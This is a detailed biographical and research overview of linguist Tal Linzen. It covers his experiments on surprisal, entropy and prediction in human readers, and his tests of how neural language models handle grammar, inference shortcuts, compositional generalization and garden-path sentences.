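# Tal Linzen: career and research from New York University to Google

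## Doctoral years at New York University: experiments on listeners and readers

Tal Linzen is a linguist and cognitive scientist who studies how people and neural networks (computer systems that learn from examples) acquire and process language. He is an associate professor of linguistics and data science at New York University (NYU) and a research scientist at Google.

Linzen has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and linguistics and a master's in linguistics, both from Tel Aviv University, according to The Org's *Tal Linzen*, an entry on a site of staff profiles. The entry also lists a research job at Imperva and a job in research and software development at Gita Technologies. It gives no dates for these jobs, but academic posts account for the years after 2015, so they most likely came before or during his doctorate. He received his doctorate in linguistics from NYU in 2015, according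 to his faculty biography, NYU Center for Data Science's *Tal Linzen*.

Linzen's publications from 2013 and 2014 include work on Russian prepositions and Hebrew possessives, as well as recordings of brain activity. The studies most relevant to his later research are in psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people understand, produce and learn language. They are based on the idea that people build up statistical expectations from the language they have already encountered. They examine the effects of these expectations and how people acquire them.

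### Surprisal and entropy

A language model is trained to assign probabilities to the next word, or to a missing word, in a text. A crude model can use counts alone, estimating how likely "steel" is after "stainless" by dividing the number of times "stainless steel" occurs in a large collection of texts by the number of times "stainless" occurs. Psycholinguists use such probabilities as a proxy for what a reader expects, and derive two quantities from them.

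Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context, −log₂ P(word | context), so a less expected word has a higher surprisal. Entropy measures uncertainty about what comes next and equals the average surprisal of the possible continuations, −Σ p log₂ p. Both are measured in bits because the logarithms are base 2.

If a verb allows two continuations and each follows half the time, each has a surprisal of 1 bit, and the entropy after the verb is also 1 bit. If a second verb has one continuation that follows 90% of the time and another that follows 10% of the time, their surprisals are about 0.15 bits and 3.3 bits. The entropy is the weighted average of the two, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. A reader who meets the second verb is less uncertain about what follows, but is more surprised if the rare continuation appears.

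### Uncertainty and reading time

Psychologists already had good evidence that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. It was less clear whether entropy also matters. If reading time depends on surprisal alone, a word with a 10% probability should take equally long whether the other 90% belongs to one alternative or is spread over a hundred. *Investigating the role of entropy in sentence processing* (Linzen and Jaeger, 2014) describes three ways that could be wrong. Competition among possible continuations might slow readers for as long as those continuations remain possible. Readers might instead slow down when a word reduces their uncertainty, an idea the linguist John Hale had proposed and called entropy reduction. A third possibility is that readers commit to a highly probable continuation and take extra time when a different one appears.

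The experiment used sentences such as "The men discovered (that) the island had been invaded by the enemy". Without "that", a reader can take "the island" as the thing discovered, until "had been" rules this out. Such sentences, called garden-path sentences, slow readers down. Linzen and Jaeger chose 32 verbs that differ in what tends to follow them. A clause follows "forget" only 9% of the time and "claim" 45% of the time, so its surprisal is 3.46 bits after "forget" and 1.15 bits after "claim". Yet the entropy over the types of phrase that can follow is almost the same for both verbs, about 1.7 bits. Other verbs had lower entropy, so the design could separate surprisal from entropy.

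Linzen and Jaeger recruited 128 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed data from 124 of them. Participants read one word at a time at their own pace. In sentences without "that", they spent longer on "had been invaded" when the verb was unlikely to be followed by a clause (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 7 times in 1,000). In sentences with "that", the effect was not significant. Surprisal predicts this pattern. The entropy over the next type of phrase had no significant effect anywhere in the sentence.

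Linzen and Jaeger then tried a more demanding measure, the entropy over every way the whole sentence could continue, including the internal structure of phrases not yet read. They computed it using a probabilistic grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with sentence structure. Such a grammar is a set of rules for building sentences, each with a probability attached. In their illustration, "discover" takes a noun phrase or a clause with equal probability, so the choice between them has 1 bit of entropy. The noun phrase has 14 bits of internal entropy and the clause has 50, so the total is 1 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 50 = 33 bits, only 1 of which comes from the choice of what follows the verb.

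Total entropy did predict reading times at the verb, and people read more slowly when less uncertainty remained after it. This goes against the competition account and fits both entropy reduction and early commitment, which the design could not tell apart. The evidence is weak, however, because the effect was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05, or 0.04 with the following word included) and a plain comparison of the verb groups had shown no difference at that point. Entropy reduction also makes a wrong prediction later in the sentence. In this grammar, "had" raises total entropy when "that" is missing, because it reveals a clause with all its possible contents. Entropy reduction therefore predicts no extra reading time at "had", but readers slowed down there.

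Surprisal is better supported here than entropy, but there is a further reason for caution about both. Hale (2016), in *Information-theoretical Complexity Metrics*, describes surprisal and entropy reduction as auxiliary hypotheses that link theories of grammar and parsing to measurements such as reading times. Testing such a measure therefore also tests the grammar behind it, and Linzen and Jaeger acknowledge that entropy is more sensitive than surprisal to how the grammar is defined. They developed the study into a journal article, *Uncertainty and Expectation in Sentence Processing* (Linzen and Jaeger, 2016), which still distinguishes the strength of readers' expectations from their uncertainty.

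### Brain activity before the expected word

Reading times also don't show whether people predicted a word before seeing it. People may read "steel" quickly after "stainless" because they had already retrieved the word, or because it fits easily once they see it. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs a measurement from before the word appears.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to track the brain's electrical activity, millisecond by millisecond, through the weak magnetic fields it produces. With a scan of each person's anatomy, researchers can also estimate where in the brain the activity arises. In *Lexical Preactivation in Basic Linguistic Phrases* (2015), Joseph Fruchter, Linzen, Masha Westerlund and Alec Marantz used MEG to record people reading two-word phrases. Fruchter and Linzen contributed equally. In a phrase such as "stainless steel", an expectation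 can arise only at the adjective, rather than building up gradually as it does in a full sentence. Using phrases of the same form also held syntax constant, a precaution that followed from an earlier MEG study of syntactic context by Linzen, Marantz and Pylkkänen (2013).

The materials were 474 adjective–noun phrases from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, with every other noun replaced by a pronounceable nonword. Sixteen people took part, and the analysis covers the 15 with an available anatomical scan. Each participant saw an adjective for 300 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 300 milliseconds, then the noun or nonword, and pressed a button to indicate whether it was a real word. The team looked mainly at the left middle temporal gyrus, a part of the temporal lobe that earlier research links to retrieving words.

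Adjectives that strongly predict one noun drew more activity in this region than adjectives that do not, and predictable nouns drew less than unpredictable ones. That pattern alone does not prove that readers had retrieved a particular noun, but word frequency provides better evidence. Common words are easier to retrieve than rare ones, so if "stainless" prompts a reader to retrieve "steel", the frequency of "steel" should affect brain activity before the word is on the screen. Between 442 and 600 milliseconds after a predictive adjective appeared, activity was indeed weaker when the expected noun was more frequent (p = 0.02). After less predictive adjectives, the expected noun's frequency had no detectable effect. Once the noun appeared, frequency mattered only for nouns that the adjective had not made likely.

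This is evidence against the strong form of the view that predictable words are easy only because they fit their context. It is also evidence against a strict version of the theory that frequency matters only as a guide to what is likely. On that version, a word's overall frequency should have no effect when the context already predicts the word. Fruchter and colleagues prefer older models in which frequency is built into the mental store of words.

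They acknowledge that their measure of predictability, which uses co-occurrence counts, cannot separate a habit of word pairing from knowledge of meaning or of the world. Deciding whether each noun was a real word may also have encouraged deliberate guessing. If people had been developing a strategy, predictability should have affected response times more as the session went on, but it did not. The data also did not settle how many nouns a reader prepares. A measure that averaged over several likely nouns fitted slightly better than one based only on the most likely noun, but the difference was not significant. In an interview, Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *How You Predict the Future Every Day* (2015), Linzen and Fruchter named this as an open question, along with whether people predict larger structures as well as words.

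Later work has narrowed what readers can plausibly be said to predict. Fruchter and colleagues had cited a 2005 experiment in which brain responses to "a" and "an" depended on whether the article matched the noun that people expected. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, which repeated the experiment in nine laboratories, reported a strong effect of predictability at the noun, but not enough evidence that people routinely prepare the noun's first sound. This weakens claims that readers predict a word's form, but it affects the MEG result less, because Fruchter and colleagues had left open whether their readers retrieved a concept, a spelling or both. Another MEG study, *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, used pairs of Mandarin sentences that shared almost no content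 words but led readers to expect the same final word. It found distinct patterns of activity for specific words about 100 milliseconds after they became predictable, which supports the idea that readers anticipate particular words.

### Sound patterns from a handful of words

Both of these studies take people's expectations as given and estimate them from large collections of text. A learner has to form those expectations from limited experience and then generalize, which means applying what was learned from some examples to new ones, especially ones that differ systematically from the training examples. Linzen studied generalization with Gillian Gallagher, a linguist at NYU, using the rules about which sounds may occur where in a word. English speakers, for instance, do not expect a word to end in the sound "h". *Rapid generalization in phonotactic learning* (Linzen and Gallagher, 2017),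 the full report, came out after Linzen had left NYU, but most of the work dates from his time there.

The participants, recruited online, listened to words of an invented language and then judged whether new words could belong to it. In one experiment with 285 English speakers, the words each person heard all began with voiced consonants, such as "b" and "z", or all began with voiceless ones, such as "p" and "s". Each person heard five of the six consonants in the class, and the experiment saved the sixth for the test. After only five words, participants had picked up the general pattern and preferred the sixth consonant to one from the opposite class, but they showed no sign yet of preferring the consonants they had heard to the one they had not.

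Another experiment replaced voicing with repetition. Half the words in the language had the same consonant twice, as in "pipa", and half had two different consonants, as in "kesa". A set of training words contained one word for each of eight consonant pairs. Four groups totaling 280 people heard between one and eight sets, and another 70 people heard sixteen. People accepted the following shares of new test words in the shortest and longest conditions.

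| Consonants in the test word | After 1 set (8 words) | After 16 sets (128 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, pair heard in training | 73% | 92% |
| Repeated, new pair | 71% | 79% |
| Different, pair heard in training | 61% | 89% |
| Different, new pair | 64% | 67% |

After one set, only repetition affected people's responses. After sixteen sets, people clearly recognized the pairs they had heard, and they still favored new repeated pairs over new mixed ones. A control group of 70, trained without any repeated consonants, showed no preference for repetition, so the other participants had not simply started with that preference.

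Linzen and Timothy O'Donnell had meanwhile built a probabilistic model of this kind of learning, *A model of rapid phonotactic generalization* (2015). It favors descriptions that use few classes of sound. Given words that begin with five different voiced consonants, it can use one statement, "words begin with a voiced consonant", instead of listing all five, so it generalizes early, as people did. With more data it should become stricter, because a missing consonant is less likely to be a coincidence. If all six voiced consonants were equally likely to begin a word, the chance that a given one would be missing from five words is (5/6)⁵, or 40%. For forty words it is (5/6)⁴⁰, less than one in a thousand. A learner who notices that a consonant is still missing after forty words should conclude that it is not allowed.

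People did not draw that conclusion. The model predicts that generalization in the repetition language will fall sharply by eight sets, but Linzen and Gallagher found no such fall. A rival family of models ignores gaps and so can explain why generalization persisted, but in those models a learner must hear several sounds of a class before extending the pattern to others. Linzen and Gallagher tested that requirement in an experiment with 441 participants, in which one group heard only one voiceless stop, "p", "t" or "k". On average, this group did extend the pattern to the other two stops, but the effect came mainly from those who had heard "k". Linzen and Gallagher call the result mixed, and no existing model fitted all the findings.

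The participants were English-speaking adults, which makes the task closer to learning a second language than a first, although six-month-old infants in an earlier study had shown a similar pattern. The judgments show the order in which knowledge becomes visible and how little exposure it takes, but they reveal much less about the process behind it. A learner might extract general rules from the training words, or store those words and compare each new one with them. If both kinds of learner can represent the same features of sounds and recognize repetition as such, their judgments are very hard to tell apart, and Linzen and Gallagher decline to choose between them. They do think it unlikely that participants were matching new words to whole remembered ones, since those who had heard "pipa" also accepted words like "keku", which shares no sounds with it.

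## Paris and Johns Hopkins, 2015 to 2020: testing neural networks on grammar

From 2015 to 2017 Linzen was a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. He belonged to two research groups there, the Laboratoire de Sciences Cognitives et Psycholinguistique (LSCP) and the Institut Jean Nicod, and worked with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the linguist Benjamin Spector.

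The job matches one advertised that May in *Postdoctoral position at the Ecole Normale Superieure, Paris* (Pinna, 2015). The notice does not name Linzen, but the length, the two groups and the two senior researchers are the same. The main task was to develop tests of how well computer models learn the meanings of words, and the outside advisers included Marco Baroni, a computational linguist who later wrote several papers with Linzen. Some of the 2016 papers on Linzen's publication list fit that task, including one with Dupoux and Spector on how word representations capture quantification, but his best-known work from Paris concerns grammar.

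### Agreement between subject and verb

In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in grammatical number. A system that matches each verb to the nearest noun will usually be right, but it will get this sentence wrong. To be right in general, a system has to identify the subject, which depends on how words group into phrases.

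Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested whether a neural network could learn this from ordinary text. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a standard design for language. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers (50 in this study). It updates the summary after each word, using learned "gates" to control how much old information it keeps. The design has no built-in representation of phrases or subjects.

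The team collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence off just before a present-tense verb, and trained the network to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They trained on only 9% of the examples and kept 90% for testing, so that even rare constructions would occur often enough to measure.

The network was wrong 0.83% of the time. This is weak evidence that it had learned grammar, because most sentences are easy, and a version given only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time. In sentences with four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while versions limited to nouns were wrong up to 84% of the time. The full network had therefore learned something about structure, but it relied heavily on the small words that mark it. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when the clause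 began with a word such as "that" and 25% when the word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Linzen and his co-authors then compared four ways of training the same kind of network.

| Task during training | Feedback | Errors on all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the number of the next verb | Singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Choose the right form of a given verb | Singular or plural | 0.8% |
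| Judge a complete sentence | Grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Predict every next word (a language model) | The word that came next | 6.78% |

The last task is the closest to learning from text alone because it includes no grammatical labels. The language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Its task was also much harder than those of the other networks, and it had no more capacity, so the team tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion adjustable weights, one of the best then available. On sentences with a single attractor, the Google model had an error rate of 28.5%, compared with 32.6% for the small model on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that training a network to predict words is not enough to teach it this kind of dependency.

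### Grammatical nonsense

Linzen helped to overturn part of that conclusion less than two years later. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen and Baroni, 2018) first dealt with a weakness in the earlier test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without identifying the subject.

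Their solution came from Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. They took sentences in four languages and replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The LSTMs had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. A prediction was correct if the model gave the right form of the target word a higher probability than the wrong one. The comparison model used counts of word sequences up to five words long.

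| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Word-sequence counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1% | 85.5% | 52.8% |
| English | 81.0% | 74.1% | 43.4% |
| Hebrew | 94.7% | 80.8% | 61.7% |
| Russian | 96.1% | 88.8% | 56.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the real sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense sentences, only two or three points above the networks. The English result is the least reliable because it is based on 41 original sentences and two constructions.

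The team also ran their English model on sentences from the 2016 study. It made far fewer errors than the Google model and came close to the network that had received explicit feedback about verbs. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the improvement to careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered most. The earlier failure therefore came from the particular models tested and did not show a limit of word prediction. In a later review, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Linzen and Baroni accepted that word prediction alone can teach a network a good deal about agreement.

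### Johns Hopkins and tests made from templates

By March 2018 Linzen had moved to the Department of Cognitive Science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. An April 2019 talk notice from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes him as an assistant professor there and the director of a lab. His Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab was active by August 2018. His job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2019), described the lab's work as a combination of linguistics, psycholinguistics and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The lab had access to an eye-tracker and large computing resources. Linzen also taught *Computational Psycholinguistics* (2019), a course that paired computer models with experiments on people. The teaching assistant was R. Thomas McCoy, the lead author of several of the lab's papers.

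Hard sentences are rare in ordinary text, and natural examples often contain clues that have nothing to do with grammar. For *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) therefore generated about 350,000 pairs of sentences from templates. Each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence that were otherwise as similar as possible. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

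The sentence pairs covered agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever", which normally need a negative word in the right structural position. Marvin and Linzen tested one LSTM trained only to predict words and another that also learned to label each word's grammatical role. They also had people recruited online choose between the same kinds of sentences.

| Grammatical sentence, with the tested word in bold | LSTM | LSTM with grammatical labels | People |
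|---|---|---|---|
| The author **laughs** | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50% | 57% | 85% |
| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84% | 89% | 78% |
| The manager that the architects like doubted **himself** | 55% | 56% | 87% |
| **No** students have ever lived here | 40% | 48% | 98% |

The networks handled simple subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to chance when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb. They did better than people on the verb inside the clause, which is next to its subject, so the difficulty was not the same for networks and people.

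These scores were averages, and accuracy varied between words. On simple reflexives, the LSTM with grammatical labels was right every time with "himself" and "themselves", but only 49% of the time with "herself". The rarity of "herself" or gender bias in the training text might explain this. Either way, a network that had learned a fully abstract rule would not depend so much on the particular word.

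The test itself was flawed because word frequency could affect the scores. A model based on word-sequence counts scored 6% on the sentences with "No students", far below chance, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that the LSTM's low score on these sentences may also reflect word frequency more than grammar.

They had also hoped to show that grammatical accuracy can diverge from the standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, but among their own three models, those that predicted text better were also more accurate on grammar. Ke Tran, Arianna Bisazza and Christof Monz found better evidence that year when they compared an LSTM with a network of a newer design. The newer network was slightly better at predicting text overall but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of agreement.

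### Shortcuts in inference

The lab found a larger gap in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). MNLI, the standard dataset for the task, had about 393,000 sentence pairs for training. BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text, scored 84% on MNLI's own test after fine-tuning (further training) on those pairs.

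In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models reached such scores with shortcuts. The simplest is to assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words. This shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of the MNLI training pairs where it applies and the wrong one for 261, so training on them does little to steer a model toward a better rule. Two narrower shortcuts are to assume that a premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words, or any complete phrase or clause within it. A model using the second would label "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying that the artist slept.

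The team built a test called HANS with 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. All four models they tried were nearly perfect on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second. Guessing would give 50%, so scores this low are good evidence that the models used the shortcuts. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", always treating the first sentence as implying the second. People recruited online averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves. Three linguists averaged 97%.

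To test whether these networks could represent who did what to whom, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples of the same types as those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, apart from one whose design ignores word order. Because the models might have memorized the templates, the team also withheld some types of sentence from training. BERT handled some of these well and failed completely on others. Separate work by Goldberg had found that BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. The most likely explanation is that BERT already had much of the relevant information, but MNLI had too few examples that would train it to use that information for inference.

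The first HANS study fine-tuned BERT once. To see how much the result depended on randomness in training, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies on the same data in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small component that produced the final answer. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. When subject and object changed places, as with the judge and the lawyer, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%. The first study's 0% was at the bottom of this range, but even the best copy did only modestly better than random guessing.

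McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later supporting evidence that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on shortcuts had settled in separate regions of the space of possible weights. Because people tend to reach similar grammars despite hearing different things as children, McCoy's team proposed models with a stronger inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. Training data that covered more kinds of sentence might also help. Linzen returned to human-like generalization in a 2020 essay.

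### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who understands "A hedgehog ate the cake" can also understand "The baby liked the hedgehog", even if they have never seen "hedgehog" used as an object. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tested neural networks for this ability, called compositional generalization. Najoung Kim was at Johns Hopkins, and Linzen had returned to NYU by the time the paper appeared.

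A model had to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat and it is the one smiling. The training set had 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the main test had 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. Some test sentences used a familiar word in a new role, often after the model had seen that word in only one training example. Others had a new structure. For instance, the training sentences had at most two levels of nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", while the sentences testing deeper nesting had between three and twelve.

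Kim and Linzen trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind BERT, from scratch. The models averaged 96–99% accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but only 16–35% on the sentences that filled the gaps, where results again varied between runs of the same design. New structures were harder than new uses of words. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) makes the same distinction and points out that the word-based cases amount to filling fixed templates.

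*ReCOGS* (2023) reports that almost no models of the time made progress on some parts of COGS, such as understanding "the cake on the plate" as a subject after seeing such phrases only as objects. But three incidental details of how the formulas are written had a large effect on scores, so a model might combine meanings correctly and still fail because of the notation.

All these scores come from older networks. Kim and Linzen's had around ten million weights and had not been trained on ordinary text beforehand, so their results are no guide to the much larger models in use in 2026. The agreement errors found in 2016 had fallen sharply by 2018, and BERT did well on agreement in 2019, but almost every model still failed some parts of COGS in 2023.

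### The reply to Joe Pater

In 2019 the linguist Joe Pater called for closer ties between linguistics and neural network research in the journal *Language*. Linzen's reply, *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2019), supports the proposal and explains the reasoning behind his tests. About 95% of the agreement cases in Wikipedia have no attractor, and only 0.25% have three or more. A model could get all of the hardest cases wrong and its average accuracy would barely change. Linguistic theory identifies which rare sentences matter, and psycholinguists know how to rule out other explanations for a correct answer.

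One of his examples is the question "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" An earlier network had preferred it to the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" That preference doesn't show that the network had learned a grammatical rule, since a model that considers only the previous word has the same preference because "who is" is more common than "who crying".

Linzen also thought that neural networks could test claims about what children must know from birth. To turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question, a learner could move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Only more complex sentences, such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", distinguish the two rules. Children may rarely or never hear questions formed from such sentences, so Chomsky proposed that they innately consider only rules based on sentence structure.

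McCoy, Robert Frank and Linzen withheld these examples from several networks, and some still learned to move the auxiliary of the main clause. This is limited evidence against the strongest form of Chomsky's claim. The networks learned from a small artificial sample of English, which may offer more clues than the speech children hear, and they made other errors that children do not. Linzen thought researchers could use neural networks without rejecting Chomsky's tradition in linguistics. In early experiments, networks that were given sentence structure as part of their input learned the question rule well.

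Linzen also proposed using language models to study human reading, but saw that this conflicted with his work on grammatical tests. A model of a human reader should make the same grammatical errors as people, while language technology should ideally make none. He suggested that researchers might have to develop the two kinds of model separately, or start from a model with good grammar and add human limits such as imperfect memory.

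## Return to New York University: language models compared with human readers

Linzen joined NYU's faculty in linguistics and data science in September 2020, according to NYU's *Welcome to 2020-2021 New Faculty Members*. He began as an assistant professor, was an associate professor by 2025, and still listed that rank on his website in August 2026. The NYU Center for Data Science lists two awards: a Google Faculty Award, for which it gives no date, and a 2023 National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty.

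Linzen shares another NSF grant, which runs from September 2025 to August 2029, with Brian Dillon, a psycholinguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who has worked with him on many studies of reading. NYU's part is $763,741, according to NSF's *Semantic Focusing*, and Dillon's is $432,656, according to UMass Amherst's *Linguistics’ Brian Dillon Receives NSF Grant to Explore AI and Human Language*, for a total of about $1.2 million. The project aims to find out why people often struggle to change their interpretation of a sentence partway through when AI models generally do not, and to modify models so that they process language more as people do.

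### Students, postdocs and collaborators

Linzen's lab kept its affiliation with Johns Hopkins for some time after he moved. A Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab roster from his years as an assistant professor lists eight former members and their next positions.

| Former member | Some of their work with Linzen | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| R. Thomas McCoy | Shortcuts in inference (HANS) | Postdoc in computer science, Princeton |
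| Grusha Prasad | How readers adapt to unusual syntax | Assistant professor of computer science, Colgate |
| Suhas Arehalli | Agreement errors in people and models | Assistant professor of computer science, Macalester |
| Aaron Mueller | Grammatical tests in several languages | Postdoc in computer science, Northeastern and the Technion |
| Najoung Kim | New combinations of familiar parts (COGS) | Assistant professor of linguistics, Boston University |
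| Sebastian Schuster | How models keep track of things mentioned in a text | Postdoc in computational linguistics, Saarland |
| Alicia Parrish | Presuppositions in everyday English | Research scientist, Google |
| Alex Warstadt | Training models on child-sized amounts of text | Postdoc in computer science, ETH Zürich |

The roster does not separate the doctoral students Linzen advised from postdocs and other members, and some of the eight have probably changed jobs since. It leaves out Marten van Schijndel, who wrote six papers with Linzen between 2018 and 2021, four of them about reading.

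The same roster lists six doctoral students at NYU: Cara Leong, Jackson Petty and William Timkey in linguistics, and Michael Hu, William Merrill and Wentao Wang in data science. The postdoctoral researchers were Kristijan Armeni, at Johns Hopkins, and Sophie Hao, a faculty fellow in data science at NYU. Kuan-Jung Huang, who led the lab's largest reading study, was a collaborator and a doctoral student with Dillon in Massachusetts.

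### The cost of a misleading sentence

Someone who reads "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" usually assumes that the girl is feeding the lamb, until "remained" rules this out. The sentence makes sense only if someone fed the lamb to the girl. "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm" means the same thing without the ambiguity, so the extra time people spend around "remained" in the first version measures how much the ambiguity slows them down.

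One explanation is that readers have to go back and rebuild the sentence, a process psycholinguists call reanalysis. Surprisal theory does without this step and, in its strong form, attributes the whole slowdown to the surprisal of "remained". Suppose that a reader who has reached "lamb" gives the correct structure a probability of 1%, and that "remained" has a 10% chance of coming next under that structure and no chance under the other. Its probability is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, and its surprisal is about 10 bits. In the version with "who was", the correct structure is certain, so the surprisal is only 3.3 bits. The theory therefore predicts a slowdown proportional to the difference of 6.6 bits.

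Van Schijndel and Linzen reported in 2021 that surprisal predicts far too small a slowdown when people read garden-path sentences. Their two datasets came from 73 and 224 readers, too few to rank the kinds of garden-path sentence by difficulty. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (2024), Huang, Arehalli and colleagues collected data from 2,000 people. Each person read 92 sentences, pressing a key to reveal each word. Forty were ordinary sentences from published texts, and the rest came from seven difficult constructions and their easier counterparts. Nobody read more than four sentences of any one type, because people may speed up as a construction becomes familiar.

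The team used the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied that rate to the difficult ones. If surprisal fully explains the difficulty, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence. They took surprisal from the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia and from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 Transformer from OpenAI.

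In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) give a simplified version of the calculation. For sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. Each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds. People slowed down by over 300 milliseconds in total on "remained" and the next two words.

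The slowdown was usually largest on the word after the critical one. The table compares the two at that word.

| Difficult sentence, with the critical word in bold | Easier version | Observed slowdown | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb **remained** relatively calm | The girl who was fed the lamb … | 202 ms | About 30 |
| The girl found the lamb **remained** relatively calm | The girl found that the lamb … | 64 ms | 10 |
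| Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors **stops** working | … the doctor stops working | 57 ms | 7 |
| Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who **decides** almost everything | … the executive of the assistant who decides … | 27 ms | 5 |

A third kind of garden-path sentence, "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", slowed readers by 150 milliseconds compared with a version that had a comma after "attacked". The models predicted similar slowdowns for all three kinds, so they got both the ranking and the size of the slowdowns wrong. The other two constructions had no reliable effect at this word.

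Many readers never recovered the correct meaning, and answers to questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" were right only 44% of the time. The agreement error in "The doctors stops" should be very surprising because it breaks a rule of grammar, yet it slowed people much less than the hardest garden-path sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers, who had no correct structure to rebuild, dismissed it as a typing error or a slip of their own memory.

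These results have two possible explanations. Language models may predict different words from the ones people expect, in which case surprisal theory could be right and the models wrong. Or predictability may be only part of what makes a sentence hard to read.

### Looking back

When people press a key to see each word, they cannot reread, and the measurement combines several stages of reading in one number. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead showed people whole sentences and tracked their eyes. This let them distinguish between cases where a reader moved on from the critical word and cases where the reader looked back. They compared data from 368 people reading sentences from the earlier benchmark with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, which came from six standard or memory-limited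 families of models and one further LSTM.

| Effect of the ambiguity at the critical word | Readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word before moving on | 17 ms | 12 ms (GPT-2) |
| Increase in the rate of looking back | 92% | At most 8% |
| Extra time before getting past the word, after looking back | 313 ms | At most 29 ms |

These figures average over the three kinds of garden-path sentence. When readers kept going, surprisal predicted roughly the right delay, except on the word after "remained" in sentences like the first example, where the delay was 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. When readers went back, every model greatly underestimated the delay. Larger models with more training predicted even smaller effects, and models with built-in memory limits did no better than the others.

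Dropping the assumption that every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time would not fix the mistake. Timkey and colleagues compared words to which GPT-2 assigned similar surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. After looking back, readers took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No rule that simply turns higher surprisal into longer reading times can fit both. The required surprisal would also be implausibly high. Even on generous assumptions, matching the low end of the rereading effect on the next word would take a difference of about 34 bits between the two versions of a sentence, but the model used for this estimate assigned no word in the experimental sentences more than 25 bits.

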